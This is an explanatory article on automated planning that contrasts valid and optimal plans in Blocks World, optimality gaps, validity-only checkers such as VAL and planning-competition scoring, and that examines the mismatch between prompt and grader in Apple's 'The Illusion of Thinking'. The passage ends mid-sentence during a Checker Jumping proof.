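# Valid plans and optimal plans: how graders that accept any correct plan distort the scores of AI models

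## What is the difference between a valid plan and an optimal one?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions, such as an order in which a warehouse robot can fetch its boxes or a route for a delivery van. Programs that do this are called planners, and research groups have entered theirs in the International Planning Competition since 1998. In the last few years, researchers have also given planning puzzles to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to test how well they handle tasks with many dependent steps. Some of these researchers ask the model for the shortest plan but count any plan that works as correct. This makes the scores harder to interpret than they seem, because a plan can work and still be longer than necessary.

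### States, actions and goals

A planning problem starts from a *state*, which is a full description of how things stand at one moment. *Actions* turn one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it. For example, a robot can't put down a box that it isn't holding. The *goal* describes what has to be true in the last state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to the goal, though it can fail to do so. Its *cost* is the number of actions in it or, if some actions cost more than others, the sum of their costs.

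*On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (2024) represents a planning problem as a tuple, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the set of facts that are true at the start, G is the set of facts that must be true at the end, and C is a function that gives each action its cost. An action a is applicable in a state s when PRE(a) ⊆ s, meaning that all of the action's preconditions are among the facts that hold in s. Taking the action adds some facts and deletes others, and the next action must be applicable in the new state. The state is fully known and actions have no random effects, so anyone with the rules can trace a plan by hand from start to finish.

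Planning researchers' favourite toy problem is Blocks World (also spelled Blocksworld), in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks. The puzzle used here comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. It has four blocks and three stack positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Reading each stack from bottom to top, the start is [A,B], [C,D], [] and the goal is [D,B,C,A], [], []. B therefore starts on top of A and D on top of C, with position 2 empty, and all four blocks must end up in a single stack in position 0.

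One move takes the top block off a stack and puts it on another stack or in an empty place. Every move counts as one step. Block D is the awkward one because it has to go to the bottom of stack 0. A plan must first move both A and B out of the way, then put them back after D is in place, with B going before C and A last.

### Two plans for one puzzle

Here are two plans for the puzzle, with the state after every move.

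| Move | Seven-move plan | State afterwards | Eight-move plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | [A,B], [C,D], [] | | [A,B], [C,D], [] |
| 1 | B to stack 1 | [A], [C,D,B], [] | B to stack 2 | [A], [C,D], [B] |
| 2 | A to stack 2 | [], [C,D,B], [A] | A to stack 2 | [], [C,D], [B,A] |
| 3 | B to stack 2 | [], [C,D], [A,B] | D to stack 0 | [D], [C], [B,A] |
| 4 | D to stack 0 | [D], [C], [A,B] | A to stack 1 | [D], [C,A], [B] |
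| 5 | B to stack 0 | [D,B], [C], [A] | B to stack 0 | [D,B], [C,A], [] |
| 6 | C to stack 0 | [D,B,C], [], [A] | A to stack 2 | [D,B], [C], [A] |
| 7 | A to stack 0 | [D,B,C,A], [], [] | C to stack 0 | [D,B,C], [], [A] |
| 8 | | | A to stack 0 | [D,B,C,A], [], [] |

Both are *valid plans* because the rules allow every action when it is taken, and the last state satisfies the goal. The definition that Silver (2025) gives to students at Princeton also states explicitly that each state in the sequence must be the one the previous action produces.

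The two plans differ from the first move. The seven-move plan puts B on top of D, even though D has to come out soon. This leaves the empty place free for A, so B can later go on top of A and leave before it. The eight-move plan puts B in the empty place, and A ends up on top of it. B has to come back before A, so the plan has to move A onto C and later off it again. Both plans then reach the same arrangement, [D,B], [C], [A], and finish in the same way.

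An *optimal plan* is a valid plan with the lowest cost that any valid plan can have. Where every action costs one, it is a shortest valid plan. The lowest cost for this puzzle is seven (the proof comes later), so the eight-move plan is *suboptimal*, meaning valid but more costly than an optimal plan. This isn't obvious from the plan itself, which never repeats an arrangement and breaks if any one move is removed. "Minimal" here means shortest, but planning textbooks also use the word for a valid plan that stops working if any of its actions are removed. The eight-move plan is minimal only in that weaker sense.

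A reader can confirm that the eight-move plan is valid by reading down its column in the table. Confirming that the seven-move plan is optimal also requires knowing that no other valid plan for the puzzle is shorter. Four blocks in three places have 360 possible arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly, but ten blocks in the same three places have about 240 million.

The comparison also includes only valid plans. For example, one four-move plan moves D, B, C and then A to stack 2. Every move is legal, and the plan builds the right tower (D, B, C, A from the bottom up), but the goal requires that tower on stack 0. The plan is therefore invalid, even though it is shorter than any optimal plan. If the goal had allowed the tower on any stack, four moves would have been the minimum, and the seven-move plan would have been valid but not optimal.

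Which plan is optimal depends on the cost of each move as well as on the goal. The seven-move plan moves B three times, and the eight-move plan moves it twice. Suppose B is heavy, so that moving it costs five while moving any other block costs one. The seven-move plan then costs 19 and the eight-move plan costs 16, which is the lowest cost possible, so the longer plan is optimal. For the 2026 numeric tracks, the organisers of the International Planning Competition define optimal plans by the sum of their action costs. From here on, each move in the four-block puzzle costs one.

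### Measuring the extra cost

Calling a plan suboptimal leaves open how bad it is. The usual measure is the *optimality gap*, the extra cost as a share of the optimal cost:

(C − C*) / C*

C is the cost of the plan being graded and C* is the cost of an optimal plan. The seven-move plan has a gap of (7 − 7)/7 = 0, and the eight-move plan has a gap of (8 − 7)/7 = 1/7, or about 14%. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade plans written by Google's Gemini models.

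The gap is easier to compare across versions of a puzzle when it is given as a share of the optimal plan's length than as a count of extra moves. The version of Blocks World that most planning researchers use has four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), so each move in the Apple puzzle would take two actions. The two plans would then have 14 and 16 actions. The number of extra actions doubles, but the gap stays at 1/7. The share doesn't show how large the puzzle is, though. One wasted move is 14% here but would be 1% if the optimal plan had 100 moves. The gap also has no upper limit. Moving B to stack 2 and back before starting the seven-move plan gives nine moves and a gap of 29%, and the plan stays valid however many times this detour is repeated.

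*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) expresses the same thing as a ratio, dividing the plan's cost by the optimal cost. An optimal plan therefore has the value 1.0, and the eight-move plan has 8/7, about 1.14. The ratio equals the gap plus one. It is useful for setting a tolerance. For example, a limit of 1.5 on this puzzle would accept every valid plan of up to ten moves.

How much a planning competition rewards an optimal plan over a merely valid one depends on what the organisers want to encourage. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes three sets of scoring rules for classical planning. In the optimal track, a planner earned 1 for solving a task optimally and 0 otherwise. In the satisficing track, it earned C*/C, with C taken from its own plan and C* from a reference plan that was optimal for most tasks. In the agile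 track, only how quickly it found a plan counted. Under these rules, our eight-move plan would earn 0 in the optimal track, 7/8 (0.875) in the satisficing track, and the same score in the agile track as a seven-move plan that took the same time to find.

A *satisficing planner* looks for a valid plan that is good enough, without guaranteeing that it is optimal. LAMA, a well-known example that Bohnet and colleagues use as a baseline, gives up that guarantee in exchange for speed.

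### What a checker does with both plans

A language model writes its plan as text, and a program called a *checker* decides whether the plan counts as correct. A *validity-only checker* tests whether the actions are valid and reach the goal, but ignores their cost. The standard one is VAL. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), VAL simulates the plan symbolically and checks whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the final state meets the goal.

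The checker's procedure is easy to follow by hand. It starts from [A,B], [C,D], []. For each move, the checker tests whether the named block is on top of its stack, and either makes the move or rejects the plan and stops. After the last move, it compares the result with [D,B,C,A], [], [].

In the seven-move plan, each block is on top of its stack when it is moved. The plan takes B and then A from stack 0, B and then D from stack 1, B from stack 2, C from stack 1, where it stands alone, and finally A from stack 2, where it also stands alone. Every move passes and the final state matches the goal, so the grader marks the plan correct.

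In the eight-move plan, B and then A come off the top of stack 0, and D comes off the top of stack 1. A then moves from the top of stack 2 to stack 1, which frees B to move. Next, A moves off the top of stack 1, which frees C. For the last move, A is alone on stack 2. Every move is valid and the final state matches the goal, so the grader marks the plan correct.

The verdicts are identical because no step in the procedure depends on the number of moves. The checker neither receives nor uses the value of C*, which is seven. It does catch real errors. It rejects the four-move plan at the final comparison because the tower stands on stack 2. It also rejects the eight-move plan if its fourth move is removed, because B then has to leave stack 2 while A is still on top of it.

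A researcher who wants to know about cost has to add a second test. Bohnet and colleagues use VAL to check validity, then calculate the gap between the cost of the valid plans and the optimal cost, which they get from a formula. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Plansformer* for a language model they had trained on planning problems. On the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, 97% of the model's plans were valid, and 95% of those were also as short as possible. A test of validity alone would have produced only the first figure.

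Many of the models in newer tests are *reasoning models*, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and those in the working are *reasoning tokens* (some authors write "thinking tokens"). According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them on a problem. OpenAI charges for these tokens at the rate for ordinary output, although customers can't see them. A plan of seven or eight moves takes up only a line or two, so on a puzzle like this one the working can be far longer than the answer. The model may use some of that working to find a plan that reaches the goal. Checking that no shorter plan exists takes more work, and the final list of moves doesn't show whether the model did any of it.

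### When the extra move matters

Whether a 14% gap matters depends on the practical effect of each extra move. A haulage firm whose vans drive routes 14% longer than necessary pays for the extra fuel and drivers' hours every day. A crane that lifts containers eight times instead of seven wears out sooner and keeps a ship in port longer. Where someone pays for each action, or repeats the same plan thousands of times, finding the optimal plan can be worth a lot of computing. In other cases any working plan will do. Someone who needs to clear a blocked corridor once loses only a minute by using a longer plan, and a robot in a changing environment may have to replan after two steps, so getting a decent plan quickly is more useful than waiting for an optimal one.

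Finding an optimal plan can also be much harder than finding a valid one. In *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms (Part 1)*, Helmert and Röger (2025) warn students that many tasks that are trivial for satisficing planners are impossibly hard for optimal ones. Taitler and colleagues report a practical example from the 2023 competition, in which planners had to fit a quantum circuit onto real hardware. The planners seemed to find some solution fairly easily, but optimal or even near-optimal solutions remained difficult.

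## Why do most checkers test only validity?

A checker can confirm that a plan is valid by following it through once, but to confirm that the plan is optimal, it has to show that no better plan exists. Researchers who grade language models can download a program that tests validity almost instantly. To test optimality, they often have to solve the planning problem themselves, and the available planners may run out of time on large problems.

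### How VAL tests a plan

The organisers of the 2002 International Planning Competition used VAL to check several thousand plans. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) define a valid plan by the two tests from the previous section, on the actions' preconditions and on the goal, and don't include cost in the definition.

Each step of the simulation takes very little work. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) gives the rule for picking up a block in the four-action Blocks World. The block must be clear, it must be on the table, and the robot arm must be empty. Afterwards the arm holds the block and those three facts are false. VAL therefore looks up three facts and changes four. A plan with twice as many actions takes about twice as long to check. The Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks needs at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a computer can check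 a million such steps quickly.

Huang and Zhang used VAL to grade language models on sets of 100 problems, including one set from Blocks World. They simulated the models' plans instead of comparing them with stored answers because a problem can have several correct plans. That is a good reason, but simulation accepts longer plans as well as equally short ones.

A shared checker also gives every team the same interpretation of the planning language. Howey and colleagues point out that even a planner proved sound is sound only under its authors' interpretation of that language. If every team checked its own plans, two teams could disagree about whether the same plan works.

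Validity isn't always this easy to test. VAL also handles plans in which quantities change continuously, such as the battery charge of Beagle 2, a Mars lander. To confirm that the charge never falls below a minimum, VAL has to find every point where the charge curve crosses that limit, and Howey and colleagues had to restrict the kinds of curve allowed to make this possible. Blocks World doesn't need this check because each move changes one arrangement directly into another.

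### Why the four-block puzzle needs seven moves

Proving that a plan is optimal takes a different kind of argument. The four-block puzzle starts from [A,B], [C,D], [] and has the goal [D,B,C,A], [], []. D must end up at the bottom of stack 0, which starts with A at the bottom and B on top. A and B must therefore leave stack 0 and come back, which takes at least two moves each. C and D need at least one move each, so any valid plan needs at least six moves.

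A six-move plan would have to move A and B exactly twice, and C and D exactly once. D's only move must take it straight from stack 1 to an empty stack 0, so A and B must both be elsewhere by then. They can't be on stack 1, because they would be on top of D, so both must be on stack 2. B left stack 0 first, so A is on top of B. Each has one move left, which must take it to stack 0, and A has to go first. That would put A below B, but the goal requires the opposite. Six moves are therefore impossible, and the seven-move plan is optimal.

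A checker can't derive this argument from the plan. A valid plan with seven moves proves only that the shortest plan has at most seven moves. Proving that it has at least seven requires reasoning about all valid plans, and the argument above works only for this puzzle's start and goal.

### How hard is it to find a plan?

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that determining whether a planning problem has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is the style of planning problem used here, in which actions add and delete facts. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially (like n² or n³, rather than 2ⁿ) with the size of the input, however long the program takes. The PSPACE-complete questions are the hardest in the class.

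The memory limit is surprising at first, because a plan can be too long to store. Bylander avoids storing the whole plan by repeatedly splitting it in half. To find out whether one state can be reached from another in N steps, the method tries every possible middle state and checks each half in the same way. Each level of splitting needs room for only one more state. With 20 facts there are about a million states, so a plan that never repeats a state can have about a million actions, but the splitting goes only 20 levels deep. The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time.

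Bylander showed that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a problem has a plan of at most k actions, where k is part of the input. So in the general case, these results don't show that optimal planning is harder than finding a valid plan. Both problems remain PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact difficulty as still unknown for actions with only one of each.

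Checking validity is much easier than checking optimality because the model has already done the search for a valid plan. VAL only has to follow that plan step by step. To confirm that a plan with C actions is optimal, a checker has to establish that no plan has C − 1 or fewer actions, which is Bylander's second question with k = C − 1.

In narrower families of problems, finding a valid plan is easier than finding a shortest one. Suppose actions have no preconditions, each makes up to three facts true, and the goal is a list of facts that must all be true. Taking every action once gives a valid plan if one exists. A shortest plan uses the smallest set of actions that makes the whole list true, and Bylander proved that deciding whether k actions are enough is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions where a program can check the evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time, and here that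 evidence is the plan. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and an *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as those. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

### Blocks World with an unlimited table

Blocks World has the same split between valid and optimal plans if the table has room for every block. Gupta and Nau proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992) that a valid plan is easy to find but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. The simplest way to get a valid plan is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up.

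This strategy takes at most twice the minimum number of moves. A block is "in place" if it and everything beneath it are already in their goal positions, and "misplaced" otherwise. If q of the m blocks are in place, then m − q are misplaced.

A block can move only when nothing is on top of it. If a block never moves, nothing beneath it moves either, so its whole position stays the same. Every misplaced block must therefore move at least once in any valid plan, so C* ≥ m − q.

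Anything on top of a misplaced block is misplaced too, so the strategy can unstack these blocks from the top without disturbing any block that is in place. Each misplaced block makes at most one move to the table and one move to its final position. The cost of the strategy's plan is therefore

C ≤ 2(m − q) ≤ 2C*

The plan's optimality gap is at most 100%, meaning it is at most twice as long as an optimal plan. Gupta and Nau prove the same bound for a slightly better procedure, which moves a block directly to its final position whenever possible.

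The simple strategy can come very close to the limit. In one example, there are ten towers of two blocks each. Every top block has to move one tower to the right, and the last has to move to the first tower. At the start, every destination has another block on it. An optimal plan puts one top block on the table, moves the other nine directly to their new towers and then moves the first block to its new tower, for a total of 11 moves. The simple strategy puts all ten on the table before moving them to their new towers, which takes 20 moves. With 100 towers, the totals are 101 and 200.

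Gupta and Nau call this kind of circular blocking a *deadlock*. Without deadlocks, their procedure always finds an optimal plan in polynomial time. A single circle like the one above isn't difficult either, because any of the top blocks can go to the table. Overlapping deadlocks are difficult because the planner has to choose which blocks to move out of the way. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving block j to the table breaks three deadlocks at once, more than any other move. But every plan that does this takes at least 16 moves, while a plan that leaves j alone at first takes 15. They proved that optimal planning is NP-hard by showing that it can encode the problem of removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no loops remain, which is known to be hard.

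Fast planning methods produce much better plans on average than in the worst case. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (1996) reports experiments in which a fast method's plans averaged well under twice the optimal length. It also conjectures that, as problems grow, the simplest fast method could be as good on average as an optimal planner. But many plans can be suboptimal even when the average gap is small, and a grader that accepts only optimal plans fails a plan with 101 moves when 100 would do.

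### What changes with three stacks

Apple's version of Blocks World has only three places for stacks, so a planner can't put ten misplaced blocks directly on the table, and the results for an unlimited table don't carry over directly. The places are also numbered, and the four-block puzzle needs seven moves rather than four only because the tower has to stand on stack 0.

Gupta and Nau also proved that optimal planning remains NP-hard on tables with a limited number of places, if that number can vary from puzzle to puzzle. Their proof uses tables with as many places as blocks, which are equivalent to unlimited tables, so it doesn't settle how hard optimal planning is when every puzzle has exactly three places. With two places, optimal planning is easy, because the planner can only move blocks from one stack to the other, and any direct plan is optimal.

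A valid plan is still easy to find with three places, at least when the goal is a single tower on stack 0. One simple method is to clear stack 0 and then build the tower from the bottom up, moving any blocks on top of the next one to the third stack first. For m blocks, clearing stack 0 takes at most m moves. When k blocks remain to be placed, at most k − 1 of them are on top of the next one, so fetching it takes at most k moves. The total is at most m + m(m + 1)/2, which is 65 moves for ten blocks.

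On the four-block puzzle, this recipe can produce the eight-move plan. It clears stack 0 by moving B and then A to stack 2, then moves D to stack 0. Next it moves A onto C to free B, places B, moves A back to stack 2 to free C, and places C. Finally, it places A. A model could get full marks from a validity-only checker by following this recipe, without looking ahead.

### How to get the optimal cost

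A researcher who wants to grade optimality needs the optimal cost, C*, for every problem in the test. Using a formula takes the least computation. For the standard Towers of Hanoi with n disks, the optimal cost is 2ⁿ − 1, so no search is necessary. But formulas apply only to particular families of problems. The one that Bohnet and colleagues used for Blocks World, for example, depends on restrictions on where the target blocks start.

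For small puzzles, a program can find the minimum number of moves by exhaustive search. Breadth-first search finds every arrangement one move from the start, then every new arrangement two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The number of rounds is the minimum number of moves. If every move is reversible, as in Apple's puzzle, a single search backwards from the goal gives this minimum for every possible start. This is practical for the four-block puzzle and even for ten blocks, but an eleventh block multiplies the number of arrangements by 13 and a twelfth by 14, bringing the total to about 44 billion.

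There is little excuse for not testing optimality in small settings. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) tested language models on finding a path through an 8×8 grid. With their best method, 89% of the plans reached the goal without breaking a rule, and 77% did so in the fewest possible steps. Calculating the second figure takes little computation because the grid has only 64 squares.

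On larger problems, researchers can use an optimal planner, often one based on A* search. For each state it reaches, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the state with the lowest total. The estimate, or heuristic, is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. When A* selects a goal state, every state still waiting has a total at least as high, and because admissible estimates are never too high, none of those states can lead to a lower-cost plan. In the four-block puzzle, the counting argument gives an admissible estimate of six at the start, so A* would have to rule out every route with a total of six before returning a seven-move plan.

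There may be far too many routes to rule out. Bohnet and colleagues ran A* with LM-Cut, a well-known admissible heuristic, and it didn't finish any of their Blocks World problems within 60 seconds. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the best optimal planner in that year's competition solved 77 tasks. A baseline that searched blindly, without a heuristic, solved 50, and one that used LM-Cut solved 34. A good heuristic takes time to calculate, and sometimes the smaller search doesn't make up for it. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) reports that blind search would have beaten the 2008 winner by one task.

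Planners built for a single type of puzzle can find optimal plans for much larger problems. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe BWOPT, a program that finds optimal plans for Blocks World with an unlimited table. They say that it copes "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't prevent a specialised program from solving most of the problems that a researcher wants to use. But BWOPT's answers don't apply to Apple's puzzle, which has three numbered places.

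Even when an optimal planner finishes, a bug could make its answer wrong. An *optimality certificate* reduces the need to trust the planner, because it is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. One kind of certificate assigns a number to every arrangement. The goal gets 0, and no move may lower the number by more than 1. If the start has the number 7, any plan needs at least seven moves to reach 0. The checker only has to test the rule for each legal move from each arrangement, without searching for a plan. The four-block puzzle has 360 arrangements with at most six moves each, so this takes at most 2,160 tests.

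The weakness of this certificate is its size, since a full list for ten blocks would have about 240 million numbers. A planner can sometimes replace the list with a short formula, but probably not always. If every optimal plan in Blocks World with an unlimited table had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, every NP question would also have short evidence for its no answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

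### How the planning competition keeps the problems apart

The organisers of the International Planning Competition handle these difficulties by keeping the optimal and satisficing tracks separate. Coles and colleagues also describe a cost-bounded track from 2018, in which planners had to find a plan with a cost below a given limit. A checker for that track only has to test the plan's validity, add up its cost and compare the total with the limit. It doesn't have to determine whether a lower-cost plan exists.

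In the optimal track, a suboptimal plan can lose a planner much more than the points for that task. Under the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008, a planner that produced even one suboptimal plan scored 0 for the whole domain, meaning every task of that type. If a planner solved 19 tasks in a domain optimally and returned our eight-move plan for the twentieth, it would lose the points for all 20. The organisers promised to try to let teams fix the bug and run the planner again. Linköping University's *Performance and Portfolios* (2019), a set of lecture slides, gives a similar version of the rules, describes the task as returning "an optimal solution or none at all", and adds that suboptimal plans in several domains led to disqualification.

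This rule is harsh, but it makes sense for a planner that is supposed to guarantee optimality, because one suboptimal plan disproves the guarantee and casts doubt on the planner's other answers. The rule still works only if someone notices that a plan is suboptimal. In 2008 the organisers planned to write specialised solvers to find the optimal costs. If they had no optimal cost for a task and no other planner found a lower-cost plan, a suboptimal answer could pass as optimal.

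In some domains, every valid plan is also optimal. Fišer and Pommerening describe one from 2023 based on Slitherlink, a logic puzzle in which the player draws a single loop on a grid. Each puzzle has one solution, and valid plans differ only in the order in which they draw its lines, so they are all optimal. A checker that tests only validity is enough there, even if the prompt asks for an optimal plan.

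The satisficing score, C*/C, has a different weakness, which is that the organisers don't always know the optimal cost C*. Fišer and Pommerening say the reference plans came from "many different means". For a separate 2023 track on planners that learn, the International Planning Competition's *IPC 2023* (2023) lists as sources specialised solvers, planners from the competition, and eight-hour runs of LAMA, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans. Some values of C* may therefore be only the lowest cost found so far.

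When someone finds a plan shorter than the best known one, the scores change even though the planners' plans stay the same. Suppose the best known plan for the four-block puzzle had eight moves. Another eight-move plan would score 8/8 = 1, as if it were optimal. Once someone found the seven-move plan, the eight-move plan's score would drop to 7/8 = 0.875.

A better reference plan can also change which planner wins. In the invented example below, planners X and Y each solve two tasks. The reference cost stays at 10 for task 1 and falls from 16 to 12 for task 2.

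| Planner | Cost on task 1 | Cost on task 2 | Score when the task 2 reference is 16 | Score when the task 2 reference is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | 1.00 + 0.80 = 1.80 | 1.00 + 0.60 = 1.60 |
| Y | 12 | 16 | 0.83 + 1.00 = 1.83 | 0.83 + 0.75 = 1.58 |

Switching from the old reference to the new one changes the winner from Y to X. The better reference plan lowers both planners' scores on task 2 by a quarter, which shrinks Y's lead there but leaves X's lead on task 1 unchanged. If a third planner in the competition produced the new reference, its entry alone would have reversed the order of X and Y. A workshop at the 2019 ICAPS planning conference listed a position paper on the general principle, *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*.

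## What did the Blocks World test in "The Illusion of Thinking" ask for, and what did it check?

The four-block puzzle comes from "The Illusion of Thinking", a June 2025 study in which Shojaee and colleagues asked language models for the shortest plan in Blocks World but accepted any valid one. They later removed the word "minimum" from the published prompt. Many people read the study for its claim that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough, so it matters whether the mismatch between instructions and grading contributed to that failure.

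### How the study worked

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles with an adjustable size N. Towers of Hanoi has N disks and Blocks World has N blocks. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides on a line. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

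For each puzzle and size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model. They mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. These models could generate at most 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle and model, both kinds scored about zero, which the researchers called a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to generate fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit.

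The study tested 2025 models, and newer ones are much stronger, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the puzzles are still in use. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends the study's Blocks World set-up and lists finding solutions "without unnecessary moves" among the skills the puzzle requires. A checker has to count moves to measure that skill.

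### What the model read and what the simulator tested

The June version of the Blocks World prompt included the start, the goal and the instruction "Find the minimum sequence of moves". Under a literal reading of that instruction, the eight-move plan for the four-block puzzle is wrong, because seven moves are enough.

A general message before the puzzle gave the rules, the answer format and a worked example. The example starts from [A,B], [C], [] and has the goal [A], [B], [C]. Its solution moves C to the third stack and then B to the second, which is as short as possible because both blocks have to move. The worked examples for the other puzzles are also as short as possible, with seven moves for three disks, three for one checker of each colour, and five crossings for two actors and their agents. A model might take these examples as a hint to keep its plan short, but they don't make a short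 plan a requirement.

The researchers graded the answers with a simulator for each puzzle. The Blocks World simulator follows the checking procedure from the first section and also checks, for each move, that the stack numbers exist and that the source stack contains a block. It ignores the number of moves, so it is a validity-only checker and accepts the eight-move plan.

Shojaee and colleagues write that a single incorrect move makes an answer wrong. In Blocks World, "incorrect" can only mean illegal, so a wasted move doesn't count against a plan.

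### How short is the shortest plan?

Checking whether plans were optimal would have been easy because the puzzles follow a pattern. Each puzzle starts with the blocks split alphabetically between stacks 0 and 1, and the goal alternates between blocks from the two stacks. With six blocks, the start is [A,B,C], [D,E,F], [] and stack 0 must end up as [F,C,E,B,D,A]. If the larger puzzles follow the same pattern as the four-block and six-block ones, the shortest plan for an even number of blocks, N, has 2N − 1 moves.

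To see why, let k = N/2 be the number of blocks in each starting stack. Call the blocks that start on stack 0 the left blocks and the others the right blocks. One plan moves every left block except the bottom one onto stack 1, which takes k − 1 moves. It then moves the bottom one to stack 2 and puts the others back on top of it, which takes another k moves. The left blocks are now on stack 2 in their original order, and stack 0 is empty. Every block can go straight to its final position, so the total is

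(k − 1) + k + 2k = 4k − 1 = 2N − 1

No plan can be shorter, and the proof extends the one for four blocks. The top block on the right (D in the four-block puzzle, F in the six-block one) must go to the bottom of stack 0, so every left block has to leave that stack and return, which takes at least two moves. Two left blocks that move only twice each can't sit on the same stack between moves, because they would return in the wrong order.

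Suppose the top right block moves only once. Just before it moves, stack 0 is empty and nothing is on top of the block, so all the left blocks are on stack 2. At most one of them can finish in two moves, and the others need at least three. Each right block needs at least one. The total is at least 2 + 3(k − 1) + k = 4k − 1.

If the top right block moves more than once, left blocks can sit temporarily on both stacks, so two of them may need only two moves each. This saves one move, but the top right block's extra move cancels the saving, so the minimum is still 4k − 1.

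The researchers could therefore have tested optimality by comparing the number of moves in each valid plan with 2N − 1. The table shows how much longer some other valid plans are. One simple method moves all the left blocks onto stack 1, then all of them to stack 2, and then builds the tower, using only one move more than the minimum. The recipe from the previous section, which digs out each block when it is the next one to go on the tower, takes k² + 2k moves.

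| Blocks | Shortest plan | Moving the whole left stack twice | Digging out each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 30 | 59 | 60 | 255 |
| 40 | 79 | 80 | 440 |

The simulator gives full marks to every plan in the table, even though the optimality gap with 30 blocks is under 2% for the simple method and 332% for the digging recipe. The accuracy score alone therefore doesn't show which kind of plan a model produced.

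### What changed in the revised version

Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper, which Apple lists among its work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. In the revision, the printed Blocks World instruction is "Find the sequence of moves", without "minimum", and the appendix describes the objective as finding a sequence of valid moves. The printed prompt now matches what the simulator checks. But the main text still gives the minimum number of moves as the objective, so the paper now describes the task in two different ways.

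The researchers also changed the reported collapse point, from about 40 blocks in June to about 30 in the revision. In their replies to critics, they explained why they dropped some sizes of Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing. They didn't explain the new Blocks World wording or collapse point there, or mention rerunning Blocks World with the new prompt.

We can't conclude that removing "minimum" made the puzzle harder for the models, because nobody outside the team can tell from these replies whether the two figures come from different prompts. Chance could also move the collapse point, since a model can score zero at a size it sometimes solves. A model that solves 5% of puzzles at some size has a 28% chance of getting none right in 25 attempts (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

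The sample sizes aren't entirely clear either. The revision gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the four-block puzzle as 44.1%, but no number of correct answers out of 25 or fewer rounds to that percentage. The smallest sample that fits is 34 answers with 15 correct, so the figure probably includes more than the 25 attempts the researchers describe.

The printed prompts also may not be exactly what the models received. The revision includes part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on Towers of Hanoi with two disks, where the model refers to an instruction to "find the minimum sequence of moves". The printed Towers of Hanoi prompt has no such instruction. The model also mentions a missing disk number in the description of the goal, but the printed template has no obvious gap there. Models do misquote their instructions, so this doesn't prove that the researchers used a different prompt. Still, anyone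 relying on the exact wording would want to see the text the researchers actually sent.

### Did the other puzzles have the same mismatch?

For Towers of Hanoi, the printed prompt doesn't include the word "minimum" in either version, and Shojaee and colleagues state in both that they don't grade optimality. A model can make extra legal moves and still pass, which is consistent with the printed task of only getting the disks to the third peg.

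River Crossing is similar. The prompt ends with the question "How should they cross the river?", and the simulator tests whether everyone gets across without breaking a rule. A plan that starts by taking an actor and their agent across and straight back is longer than necessary, but it still answers the question.

The June prompt for Checker Jumping did ask for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator didn't check whether a solution was the shortest. This had no effect because every complete solution has the same length.

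The puzzle starts with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backwards. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, so N² pairs must change order. Only jumps change the order, each jump changes it for exactly one pair, and no pair can change back, so every solution has exactly N² jumps.

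The number of slides is fixed too. Checkers of the same colour can't pass each other, so each keeps its place in the order and ends up N + 1 spaces further on. The 2N checkers travel 2N(N + 1) spaces in total. Each jump covers two spaces, so the jumps account for 2N² of them. This leaves 2N(N + 1) − 2N² = 2N spaces, and each takes one slide. The total number of moves is

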